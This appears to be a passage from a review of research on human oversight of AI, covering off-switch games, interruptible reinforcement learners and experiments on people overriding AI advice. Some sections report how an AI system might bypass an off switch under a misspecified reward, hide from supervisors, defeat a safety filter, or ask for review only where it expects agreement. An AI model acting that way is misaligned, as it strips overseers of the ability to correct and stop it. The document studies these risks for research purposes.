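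Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. A rational person who knows what the action is worth will allow it in the good case and stop it in the bad one, so waiting is worth 8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a person, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is highly confident of one.

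The gain comes from the information in the person's choice. If the person pressed the switch at random in 20% of cases, waiting would be worth only 3.2, and the robot would do better to act.

People also make mistakes. In the example, if the person judges wrongly in a tenth of cases, waiting is still worth 6.8. Once they are wrong more than a third of the time, the robot does better by acting alone. For a robot that is 98% sure the action is good, that threshold falls to about 4%. The paper illustrates this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

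The same trade-off has a general form when the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The gain from waiting is then

*σ*²*s* − |*μ*|*c*,

where *c* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and *s* is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if lightning threw the switch. The first is the value of the person's judgement, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates preferences from what the person communicates: if the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

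Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. They also find that adding more uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A robot that is too uncertain discounts its own information, while an overconfident one discounts the person's.

The game also gives the robot no other way to learn what the person wants. If the robot had one, it might disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide.

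### When each side knows something the other does not

In the off-switch game, the person already knows everything relevant, so nothing is lost if the robot always waits for the person to decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information, but still assumes that the person is rational and that the AI assistant shares the person's objective.

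In their main example, someone wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant obtains code that works on version 1.0 alone (legacy code) or on version 2.0 alone (modern code), again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code fails harmlessly on the newer one. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

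| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, approval would bring +3 or −5, an average of −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it would bring −1 or +5, an average of +2, so the person approves. With these choices, the average across both versions is 1.

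Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. Legacy code brings +3 or −1, an average of 1. When the assistant asks, the person can infer that the code is modern, so they refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well.

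The arrangements differ in whose information they use. An assistant that decided everything alone would average 0.5, the AI-alone benchmark. Requiring approval in every case doubles the average to 1 but does not use the assistant's information about the code. Pooling all the information would average 2. The best arrangement without any messages is selective automation, which comes close to 2. The assistant decides the case where the loss from a mistake is 1 and leaves the person the case where the loss is 5.

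Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant can always wait without any loss if its information is redundant, meaning that it adds nothing about the outcome to what the person already observes. If the person's information is redundant given what the assistant observes, the assistant never needs to wait. Both results hold even if neither side knows the full truth.

It would be natural to conclude that better-informed people should receive more of the decisions. A variant of the example shows that this can be wrong. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

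| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to wait every time. The person then refuses when the version starts with 1 and approves when it is 2.0, and the average is 1. If the person sees the full number, the assistant does best to run code A without asking and wait only with code B, and the average rises to 4/3.

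The assistant stops asking about code A because seeing the full number makes the person worse at judging it. A person who sees the full number refuses on 1.0, where code B would be disastrous, and approves on 1.1, where code B works. Both choices are wrong for code A, which helps on 1.0 and does harm on 1.1. If the assistant kept asking about both codes, the average would be 7/6, which is higher than the less informed person's 1 but lower than 4/3. Garber and colleagues also find, surprisingly, that giving the assistant less information can lead it to ask less often.

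Communication can solve the problem only if there is enough of it. An assistant that can report everything it observes can always leave the decision to the person. When the set of messages is limited, adding one more can take the assistant from always waiting for the person's decision to almost never waiting. If the person ignores what the assistant's request implies and decides only on their own evidence, giving them more evidence can lower the average payoff.

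Both sides receive the same payoff in this example, and it rises even though the assistant defers less, so less deference is not a loss by the model's measure. Garber and colleagues note that a formal payoff may leave out things people care about, in which case an assistant that acts alone to raise it could still be a concern. They also leave open how often such examples arise in practice. The result does show that the rate of deference cannot be used to measure how well a system uses human knowledge.

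### A request for review as a warning

In the file example, the person can learn about the code from the assistant's requests. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, examines what happens when the person does not make such inferences. In Tong's model, the AI system knows how good its proposal is, the person knows how much each outcome matters, and the person can override only if the system asks.

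In the example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf at high speed. If the rack is sound, the retrieval has an 80% chance of a faster pick worth 500, a 15% chance of a slightly misaligned one worth 200, and a 5% chance of a result worth 0, for an average of +430. If a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, there is a 70% chance that the stack topples, at a loss of 1,000, and a 20% chance that the item drops, at a loss of 700, for an average of −840. The robot's sensors can detect the damage, but the operator on the warehouse floor cannot.

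The operator knows only that there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the retrieval seems to be worth

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

An operator who relies on that figure will let the robot proceed even if it asks. Asking costs 100 and would change nothing, so the robot does not ask. It goes ahead with a retrieval that its own sensors show to be harmful, although it shares the operator's objective.

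Now suppose the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, and both sides know this. An operator who wants hazards stopped then learns from a request that the retrieval is worth −840, and stops it. The robot puts a 50% chance on this kind of operator. The other kind values the retrieval even with the damaged bracket. In a hazardous case, asking therefore avoids an average loss of 420 but itself loses 100, for a net gain of 320. Hazards occur 30% of the time, so the average gain is 0.3 × 320 = 96. For an operator who certainly wants hazards stopped, the expected value of the arrangement rises from 49 to 271.

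Without this understanding, the operator would step in only if the chance of a hazard exceeded 430/1,270, or about 34%, which is just above the 30% in the example. With it, the frequency of hazards does not affect whether the robot should ask. Asking is worthwhile as long as the chance that the operator would want to stop a hazard exceeds 100/840, or about 12%.

The warning works because it is selective. If the robot asked before every retrieval, its requests would contain no information, the operator would go on trusting it, and the average would drop from 49 to −51. A rule that sends every case to a person for approval can therefore destroy a useful signal. With these payoffs and an operator who wants hazards stopped, even imperfect warnings are worth having until the robot also asks about roughly 60% of safe retrievals.

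The operator may eventually come to understand the requests. Tong's model is a contextual bandit, a repeated decision in which each round changes what people believe but not the physical situation in the next round. If the robot never asks, the operator learns from accidents. In the example this is quick but damaging, since 90% of hazardous retrievals end in a toppled stack or a dropped item. The robot can instead make a request that the operator will ignore, because the operator will then take the next one seriously. Tong proves that this beats never asking if the operator is likely enough to care. If the next round counts for 90% as much as the current one, the required probability rises only from 12% to about 13%. Tong does not compare this approach with learning from accidents, and the best mixture of the two remains an open problem.

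### Which results need shared goals

The off-switch game, its partially observable version and Tong's model all give the person and the AI system the same payoff. Without that assumption, the system may have no reason to defer. In the earlier example, an action had an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If a badly specified reward gives the robot +1 instead of −20 in the bad case, the robot earns 8.2 on average by acting at once and 8 by waiting, so it bypasses the person. Uncertainty about the person's wishes does not make the robot wait, because its reward no longer depends on them.

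Tong's warning also depends on shared goals. A robot that gained from standing idle would have a reason to ask about safe retrievals too, and the operator could no longer rely on its requests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest using a system's willingness to seek human input as evidence about its goals, since a badly aligned system loses more from an override than a well-aligned one does. They warn that counting requests would not be enough, because a system could ask only where it expected agreement or had little to lose.

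The result on redundant information is partly an exception. If a rational person already knows everything the system knows, a designer can require approval for each proposed action without losing any information, whatever the system's goals are. Shared goals are needed only for the system to accept this requirement voluntarily.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate withholds information only when the two sides' aims differ enough, but effort can fall without such a difference. The subordinate's expected benefit from being informed, (1 − *E*)*b*, has no term for how closely their aims agree. Effort falls because it is costly and because the superior's knowledge can make it redundant.

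All of these are results about optimal behaviour under stated payoffs, and the measured behaviour of language models need not follow them.

### Learning from interruptions

Many AI systems do not calculate the value of waiting. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, and interruptions become part of its experience. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside to protect it, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the interruptions unintentionally teach the robot to stay inside, although its designer considers the outdoor work more important.

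Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions do not bias what it ultimately learns, so that it comes to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the learner's behaviour, not an event in its surroundings. Whether this works depends on how the learner updates its estimates.

Interruptions affect two standard learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, differently. Q-learning estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. Once the robot is outside, its best action is to carry a box, so Q-learning values going outside at about 1, even if a person often prevents the robot from finishing. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next, including a forced shutdown, so it values going outside at about 0.5, and the robot learns to prefer sorting boxes. Orseau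 and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, although a simple modification makes it so.

The proof holds only if the robot keeps exploring and the button sometimes fails to interrupt it at first, with the chance of success rising towards certainty over time. Those early failures are a drawback in an emergency stop, but without these conditions the robot might never learn how valuable outdoor work is.

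Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is not a reliable alternative. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which deletion distorts what the system learns. If people interrupted the robot only when it slipped on a ramp, for instance, the remaining data would make the ramp look safe. The selective labels problem therefore also affects training.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis from interruptions to any case in which the action carried out may differ from the one the system chose. They find that the response depends on what the learning rule optimises:

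| What the rule optimises | Example | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward, judged only by results | Evolution strategies, which try out varied versions of a system and favour those that earn more | Can learn to avoid them by any means that raises reward |
| Reward now plus the value of the best next action | Q-learning | Ignores them |
| Reward now plus the value of the next action the system would choose | A variant of Sarsa | Ignores them |
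| Reward now plus the value of the next action actually carried out | Standard Sarsa | Can steer away from situations where overrides are costly, but ignores an override of the current action |

A system could avoid being overridden by hiding from a supervisor, disabling an off switch, or choosing actions that a filter fails to block. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which a system learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

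Ignoring overrides also has drawbacks. Langlois and Everitt point out that a system that ignores changes to its actions will also fail to notice and avoid damage to itself. It may also discard useful human information. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has specified the right reward, so an interruption gives the system no information about its task. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the system does not know the right objective, and the person's decision to stop it is evidence about what the objective should be.

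A system that people override for several reasons needs to learn from some overrides and ignore others. When a loan officer refuses a borrower because of something said in an interview, the refusal contains information that the system could learn from. When the officer stops a batch of loans because the lender has run out of money that month, the decision contains no information about those borrowers, and the system should not learn to score them lower. The two decisions look the same in the data unless somebody records the officer's reason, as the Zhejiang lender requires its officers to do.

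## Controlled experiments on information the AI lacks

A lender's files record what an officer decided and sometimes why, but never everything the officer knew. In an experiment, researchers control what information the participants and the AI have. They can give participants a fact, withhold it from the AI, and measure how much it improves the final decisions. They can also let participants change the AI's answers when they have no information that the AI lacks, which is a useful starting point.

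### Changing answers without private information

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict US high-school students' percentile ranks in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject. They chose between an estimate from a statistical model, which used the same nine facts, and an estimate from another person. The researchers picked nearly identical estimates and told participants that both sources were typically off by 15 to 20 percentiles. The chosen estimate became the final answer for one group, while the other group could change it first.

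People liked being able to change the estimates. They picked the model 66% of the time when they could not make changes and 7 percentage points more often when they could. They also felt more confident in their answers when they could make changes. But they changed 63% of the estimates, and their average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 in the group that could change nothing.

Participants were also slightly less likely to change the worst estimates. They adjusted 60% of the quarter furthest from the truth, compared with 64% of the others, and made smaller adjustments to the worst ones. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake". The numbers support that, but the task gave people little chance to do better. The model had already used the whole profile, so its biggest errors were probably about students who were unusual in ways the profile did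 not show, and nobody reading the same profile could have reliably identified them.

The increase in error is only about 3%, and an organisation might accept it if the right to adjust persuaded people to give up a worse method. In this experiment the alternative was as accurate as the model, so the extra uptake brought no benefit. The extra uptake would offset the added error if the alternative were about 6 percentiles less accurate than the model. This assumes that adjusting adds 0.6 percentiles to the error of the 73% who use the model and does not affect anyone else.

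### A photograph the AI never saw

In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) gave some participants information the AI did not have. They trained a model to predict house prices from the street, city, size, and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. For each of 15 houses, participants entered their own estimate, saw the model's, and submitted a final figure. One group had the same data as the model, and the other also saw a photograph of the house. The final analysis covered 101 people.

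| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Whichever separate estimate was closer, house by house | $120,085 | $101,110 |

People who had the photograph improved on the AI by about 9%, even though their own estimates were still much worse than the AI's, while people without it did not improve on the AI significantly. People who are less accurate than an AI overall can therefore still improve its results when they have information it lacks.

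The last row of the table measures how much of the possible improvement participants missed. Choosing the closer of the two estimates for every house would have brought the photograph group's average error $61,970 below the AI's. Participants in that group achieved $27,860 of that reduction, or 45%, on houses where their own estimate was closer, compared with 34% in the group without photographs. But they also moved some of the AI's estimates in the wrong direction, which added a net $12,789 to their average error and left an improvement of $15,071.

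The 45% figure probably understates how well people did, because nobody could know in advance which estimate was closer. Picking the closer of two imperfect estimates with hindsight reduces error even when neither side has private information, as the column without photographs shows. The effect of the photograph is more informative. The photograph reduced the error in the last row by $18,975 and the error of the actual final estimates by $12,086, about 64% as much. By this rough measure, people used most of the information the photograph gave them.

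A difference in skill between people and the AI can help in a similar way. In a second experiment, Hemmer and colleagues used two AI models that were equally accurate on 15 distorted images, one of which they had trained to do well on images that people find hard. With that model, both the potential gain from collaboration and the gain that people achieved were larger.

### The same weight in every case

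Participants in the house experiment only partly corrected some of the AI's errors and made some of its good estimates worse. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, trace both mistakes to one habit, which they call naïve advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give the algorithm roughly the same weight every time, whether or not they have information it lacks.

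Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 units of each of two products. The manager interprets the ordinary sales data less accurately and would forecast 120 for each. But the manager also knows that a local festival, which is missing from the algorithm's data, will add 40 sales of the second product, and so forecasts 160 for that one. If the algorithm's forecasts are correct apart from the festival, actual sales will be 100 and 140. A manager who always averages the two forecasts will submit 110 and 130, which is 10 too many for the first product and 10 too few for the second. The correct weight on the manager's own forecast is zero for the first product and two-thirds for the second, so no single weight gives an accurate forecast for both.

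Write *w* for the weight that the manager puts on their own forecast, *e* for their error in reading the shared data, and *u* for the effect of what only they know. The final forecast is then too high by

*we* − (1 − *w*)*u*.

When the manager has no private information, *u* is zero and the error is *we*, so the manager should have followed the algorithm more closely. When *u* is large, the second term dominates and the manager should have departed further from the algorithm. The same manager therefore relies on the algorithm too little for some products and too much for others. General advice to trust the algorithm more, or to trust it less, reduces one term and increases the other.

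Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which people forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They found the habit they expected, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The researchers then tried two remedies. In one experiment, they told participants which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and error fell by 25%. The same remedy follows from the double-counting model in an earlier section, so the result does not show which of the two mistakes people were making. In another experiment, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%.

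In the shop example, a manager following this second approach would start from 100 and add 40 for the festival. The manager's own reading of the sales data, with its error *e*, would not affect the result. But the method requires people to separate what they alone know from their general impression of the case, which is easy with a festival but may be harder for an officer who feels uneasy about a borrower after a half-hour interview.

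### Showing the AI's reasoning

People may not make full use of information the AI lacks, even when told what it is. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, told participants exactly which fact the AI was missing and varied how much of its reasoning they saw.

The 752 participants played hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula turned the three ratings into a chance of being hired, with personality counting most. Participants learned the pattern from 10 past decisions. They then judged 20 candidates without seeing the personality ratings, and another 20 with them. The AI, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw the same past cases but never the personality ratings. The researchers set the weights in the formula so that the AI would be more accurate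 than people on the first 20 candidates and less accurate on the second 20.

For each candidate, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. Each correct decision earned 7.5 cents. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another saw a short paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw a longer version with three arguments. Both versions of the reasoning appeared word by word.

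| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between the phases (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups did much better and followed the AI less often once they had the rating. Even the people who saw the extensive reasoning gained more than four-fifths as much as those who saw none. "Crowds out" is therefore a strong phrase, though both kinds of reasoning reduced the gain by a statistically significant amount.

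The design excludes several explanations for this result. Participants knew that the AI lacked the rating, so they were not assuming that its recommendation already included it. They had committed to their own answer first, so the AI's answer was not their starting point. They had also already judged the candidate, so the effort-saving in Holstein and colleagues' model can explain little of the result. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that visible reasoning persuades people by making the AI seem more capable. But they were surprised that longer reasoning produced no more agreement than a single paragraph, because research on persuasion generally finds that more elaborate arguments are more convincing. They also cite earlier evidence that justifications written by a language model can weaken people's oversight when they evaluate early-stage innovations.

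The gain in accuracy is the difference between the two phases, so a smaller gain can reflect better decisions in the first phase as well as worse ones in the second. People who saw reasoning did modestly better in the first phase because it led them to follow the AI, which was more accurate than they were at that stage. With extensive reasoning, agreement with the AI in that phase was 2.0 points higher than with none. If every extra agreement replaced a wrong answer with a right one, this would account for 2.0 of the 3.2 points by which the gain fell, and the harm to decisions made with the personality rating could be little more than 1 point.

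Participants also did not see the AI's raw reasoning. For the extensive version, the researchers had a model write three arguments that all supported the final decision. For the brief version, they asked for a single line of reasoning that ended in a clear decision. Both versions therefore read more like a case for the recommendation than a record of how the AI reached it. A language model's raw reasoning often includes doubts and changes of direction, which could help a reader notice that an answer is unreliable, so people might respond differently if they saw it.

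The experiment also can't show how much of the rating's value people lost in total, because the group that saw no reasoning may have discounted the rating too, and the experiment didn't compare participants with someone who used all three ratings perfectly. It does show that the way an AI presents its answer can change how much people use their own information, even when the answer and the information stay the same.

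### Averages across many experiments

Most research on people working with AI does not isolate private information so carefully. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the older of the team's two meta-analyses, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

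*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports two opposite results behind that average. The combination beat people by 0.46 standard deviations where people alone were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI alone was better. According to MIT Sloan, the combinations did worse on tasks that involved making decisions and better on those that involved creating content.

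The first split may occur because people who are good at a task can also tell when a recommendation is wrong. If so, overrides should become less useful as AI improves, unless people contribute something other than general skill. The team's newer meta-analysis, on generative AI, found a larger shortfall, which fits that expectation, though the two sets of experiments differ in many other ways.

However, the people with photographs in the house-price experiment improved on the AI even though they were the weaker judges, so the split is not a rule about who should decide.

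### Feedback, stakes and ready-made facts

Neither Sele and Chugunova nor Chen, Gao and Liang told participants during the task whether their decisions had been right. Their reasons were that many organisations learn outcomes late or never, and that feedback might have led the groups in the hiring experiment to learn at different speeds. But people who never see outcomes can't discover whether their own information is better or worse than the AI's.

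Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked how common this is in the 74 publications behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Berger and colleagues then compared the results with and without feedback, again measuring the combination against the better of the person and the AI:

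| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Results where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

The negative figure for explanations without feedback is the best supported of the four. It comes from 148 results, and its 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value) lies entirely below zero. The positive figure for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to +0.48. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

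The hiring experiment fits this pattern. Participants saw the AI's reasoning but got no feedback, and the reasoning reduced what they gained from their own information. Perhaps people who could check the AI's arguments against outcomes would learn when to ignore them. However, no study in the collection varied only feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The later published version, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, has a more cautious title and calls for experiments that vary learning opportunities directly.

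In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. That is encouraging, but an overseer also needs to learn to recognise the cases in which to overrule the AI.

Small stakes also limit these experiments. A failed override in the hiring experiment cost 7.5 cents, and participants did not have to explain it to a manager. In the house-price experiment, the best tenth of participants earned an extra pound. With stakes this small, an experiment can hardly detect the fear of blame that McLaughlin and Spiess describe. Larger stakes would also give people more reason to think hard about each case, so the loss outside the laboratory could be greater or smaller. Participants also did not personally care who got hired or what a house was worth, so the experiments don't test Xu's concern that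 a well-informed person may use the information for different ends.

The private information was also unusually easy to use. In the hiring experiment, participants received it as a number from 1 to 5, after a training round that emphasised it, and were told that the AI did not have it. By contrast, the Zhejiang loan officer who learned that a lawsuit would soon end had to ask about it, judge whether the borrower was telling the truth, and realise that the answer might change the decision. The experiments measure how people weigh private information once they have it, but not how often they have any or fail to notice that they do.

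Most of the participants were not experts in the task. Chen, Gao and Liang think that an AI's reasoning could persuade experts either more or less than it persuades non-experts. A doctor might trust their own knowledge more than an online participant playing a hiring manager would, or might find an argument more convincing because it uses medical language.

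## Experiments with working professionals

Years of practice might help radiologists, other doctors, recruiters and bankers notice when an AI system is wrong, or might make them too sure of their own judgement. Experiments with professionals have found both overreliance and underreliance on AI, sometimes in the same people within a single session.

### Radiologists and the patient's history

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether each called for treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad groups of conditions, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it.

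All the radiologists saw the X-ray. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an academic system called CheXpert, uses only the X-ray, so the history is the radiologists' private information. It can help them interpret an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy patch may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. Without a cough, the patch is more likely to be blood, which can point to cancer.

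Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with five chest specialists, who read each X-ray along with the patient's history. A condition counted as present if the specialists' average probability estimate for it was above 50%.

Seeing the history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%. Seeing the AI's predictions did not reduce it significantly, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists' estimates moved 18.3% closer to the AI's predictions when they could see them, so they had not ignored the AI. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own estimates would have scored 0.88 on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking of patients, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

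The history helped radiologists about as much with the AI as without it, so there is no sign that the AI's predictions led them to discount information only they had. This benefit may be slightly overstated, because the specialists who set the standard had read the same notes, and a misleading note could have led them and the participants to the same mistake.

The AI's average effect combines gains and losses. Its predictions helped radiologists when it was confident that a condition was absent. When it was uncertain, radiologists who saw its prediction did worse than those who did not. This suggests that those who saw it weighed the evidence incorrectly, because having more evidence should not, on average, make someone who weighs it correctly do worse.

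### How the design separates two errors

Agarwal and colleagues consider two explanations. Radiologists may give the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They may also show the correlation neglect described earlier, treating the AI's prediction as independent of what they have seen even though both come partly from the same X-ray.

To separate these errors, the researchers needed to know what each radiologist thought about a patient before seeing the AI's prediction. Most of the participants (159) never saw the same patient twice, so their readings could not show this. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart to help them forget the earlier readings. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. With this order, a remembered AI prediction could not influence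 the unaided reading, but the design can't separate the AI's effect from the effect of a second look.

With these paired readings, the researchers could estimate what each radiologist should have concluded. If a radiologist alone gives one probability and the AI gives another, the right answer is the share of such cases in which the condition is present. A machine-learning model estimated that share, and the researchers compared it with what the radiologist reported after seeing the AI's prediction. They described the difference with the equation

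log odds reported = *b* × (AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds without the AI).

A radiologist who reasons correctly has *b* and *d* equal to 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is not already in their own estimate. Underweighting the AI means that *b* is smaller than *d*. Neglecting the overlap means treating all of the AI's evidence as new.

If *d* is 1, underweighting alone can't make decisions worse, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Neglecting the overlap can move the radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and for a particular patient the radiologist's estimate is 50% and the AI's estimate is 30%. If 40% of patients with this pair of readings have the condition, the radiologist should come down to 40%. But 30% is three times the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats it as independent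 evidence multiplies the odds by nearly 4 and goes up to 79%. With a *b* of 0.26, the value that Agarwal and colleagues estimate, the radiologist goes up only to 59%, which is still the wrong direction.

The radiologists did behave like this. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the probabilities they reported on average, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the readings by how the AI's evidence would affect a radiologist who took it at face value. In the table, error is the distance between the reported probability and the specialists' answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative change is an improvement.

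| Effect of taking the AI's evidence at face value | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Predicted change if radiologists only underweighted the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.143 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.008 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.060 |

If underweighting were the only problem, error would fall in every row, but it rose in two. The three observed changes, weighted by their shares, almost cancel out, which explains how an accurate AI could influence radiologists without helping them on average.

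The version of the equation with both errors fits the data best, with a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88. It predicts the direction of the change in every row but understates the size, predicting an improvement of only 0.018 in the first row. The researchers also did not register this analysis in advance. The evidence that radiologists often moved the wrong way is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact weights.

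Lack of effort is a less likely explanation. Randomly chosen radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the bonus did not significantly change the results. Seeing the AI's predictions made radiologists about 4% slower, so they were not using the AI to save time. The bonus finding also fits double counting, which a bonus should not correct.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should decide up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The advantage of this selective automation comes from radiologists' errors in combining the evidence. Without those errors, many more cases should go to a radiologist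 who sees the AI's prediction. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read a case the same way if they knew the AI had passed it on to them.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Radiologists can also follow an AI too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

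| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The differences between the columns may be larger than the harm from incorrect suggestions, because they also include any help radiologists got from correct ones. Still, very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases with an incorrect suggestion.

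### A heart-sound AI that stops working

Users can also come to trust a system over months before it begins to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 48 participants, 30 of them practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's recommendations. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but had edited its recommendations so that nine out of ten were correct in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as a further sign that the system was malfunctioning.

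Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation first. The others had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation and could then change it. This safeguard, a form of cognitive forcing, is meant to stop people from using the AI's answer as their starting point.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, the AI made only one mistake and was right 90% of the time. Participants did worse because they overrode it too readily. Even if every participant caught the AI's mistake, an accuracy of 81% means they also overturned nearly two correct recommendations each, on average, so at most 35% of their overrides were right. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so participants were right only when they overrode it. They did so 58% of the time, when they should have done so every time.

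Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not protect participants. In the last block, those who decided first got 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The decide-first group's initial answers were more accurate than their final ones, and had not become significantly less accurate over the experiment. It is less clear whether deciding first did harm. The 13-point difference in the last block could be chance, since it is about 1.75 times its standard error, judging by the reported spread of scores. However, the pattern across all four blocks did differ significantly between the groups.

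Participants became less confident in their initial answers as the AI deteriorated, although those answers were about as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

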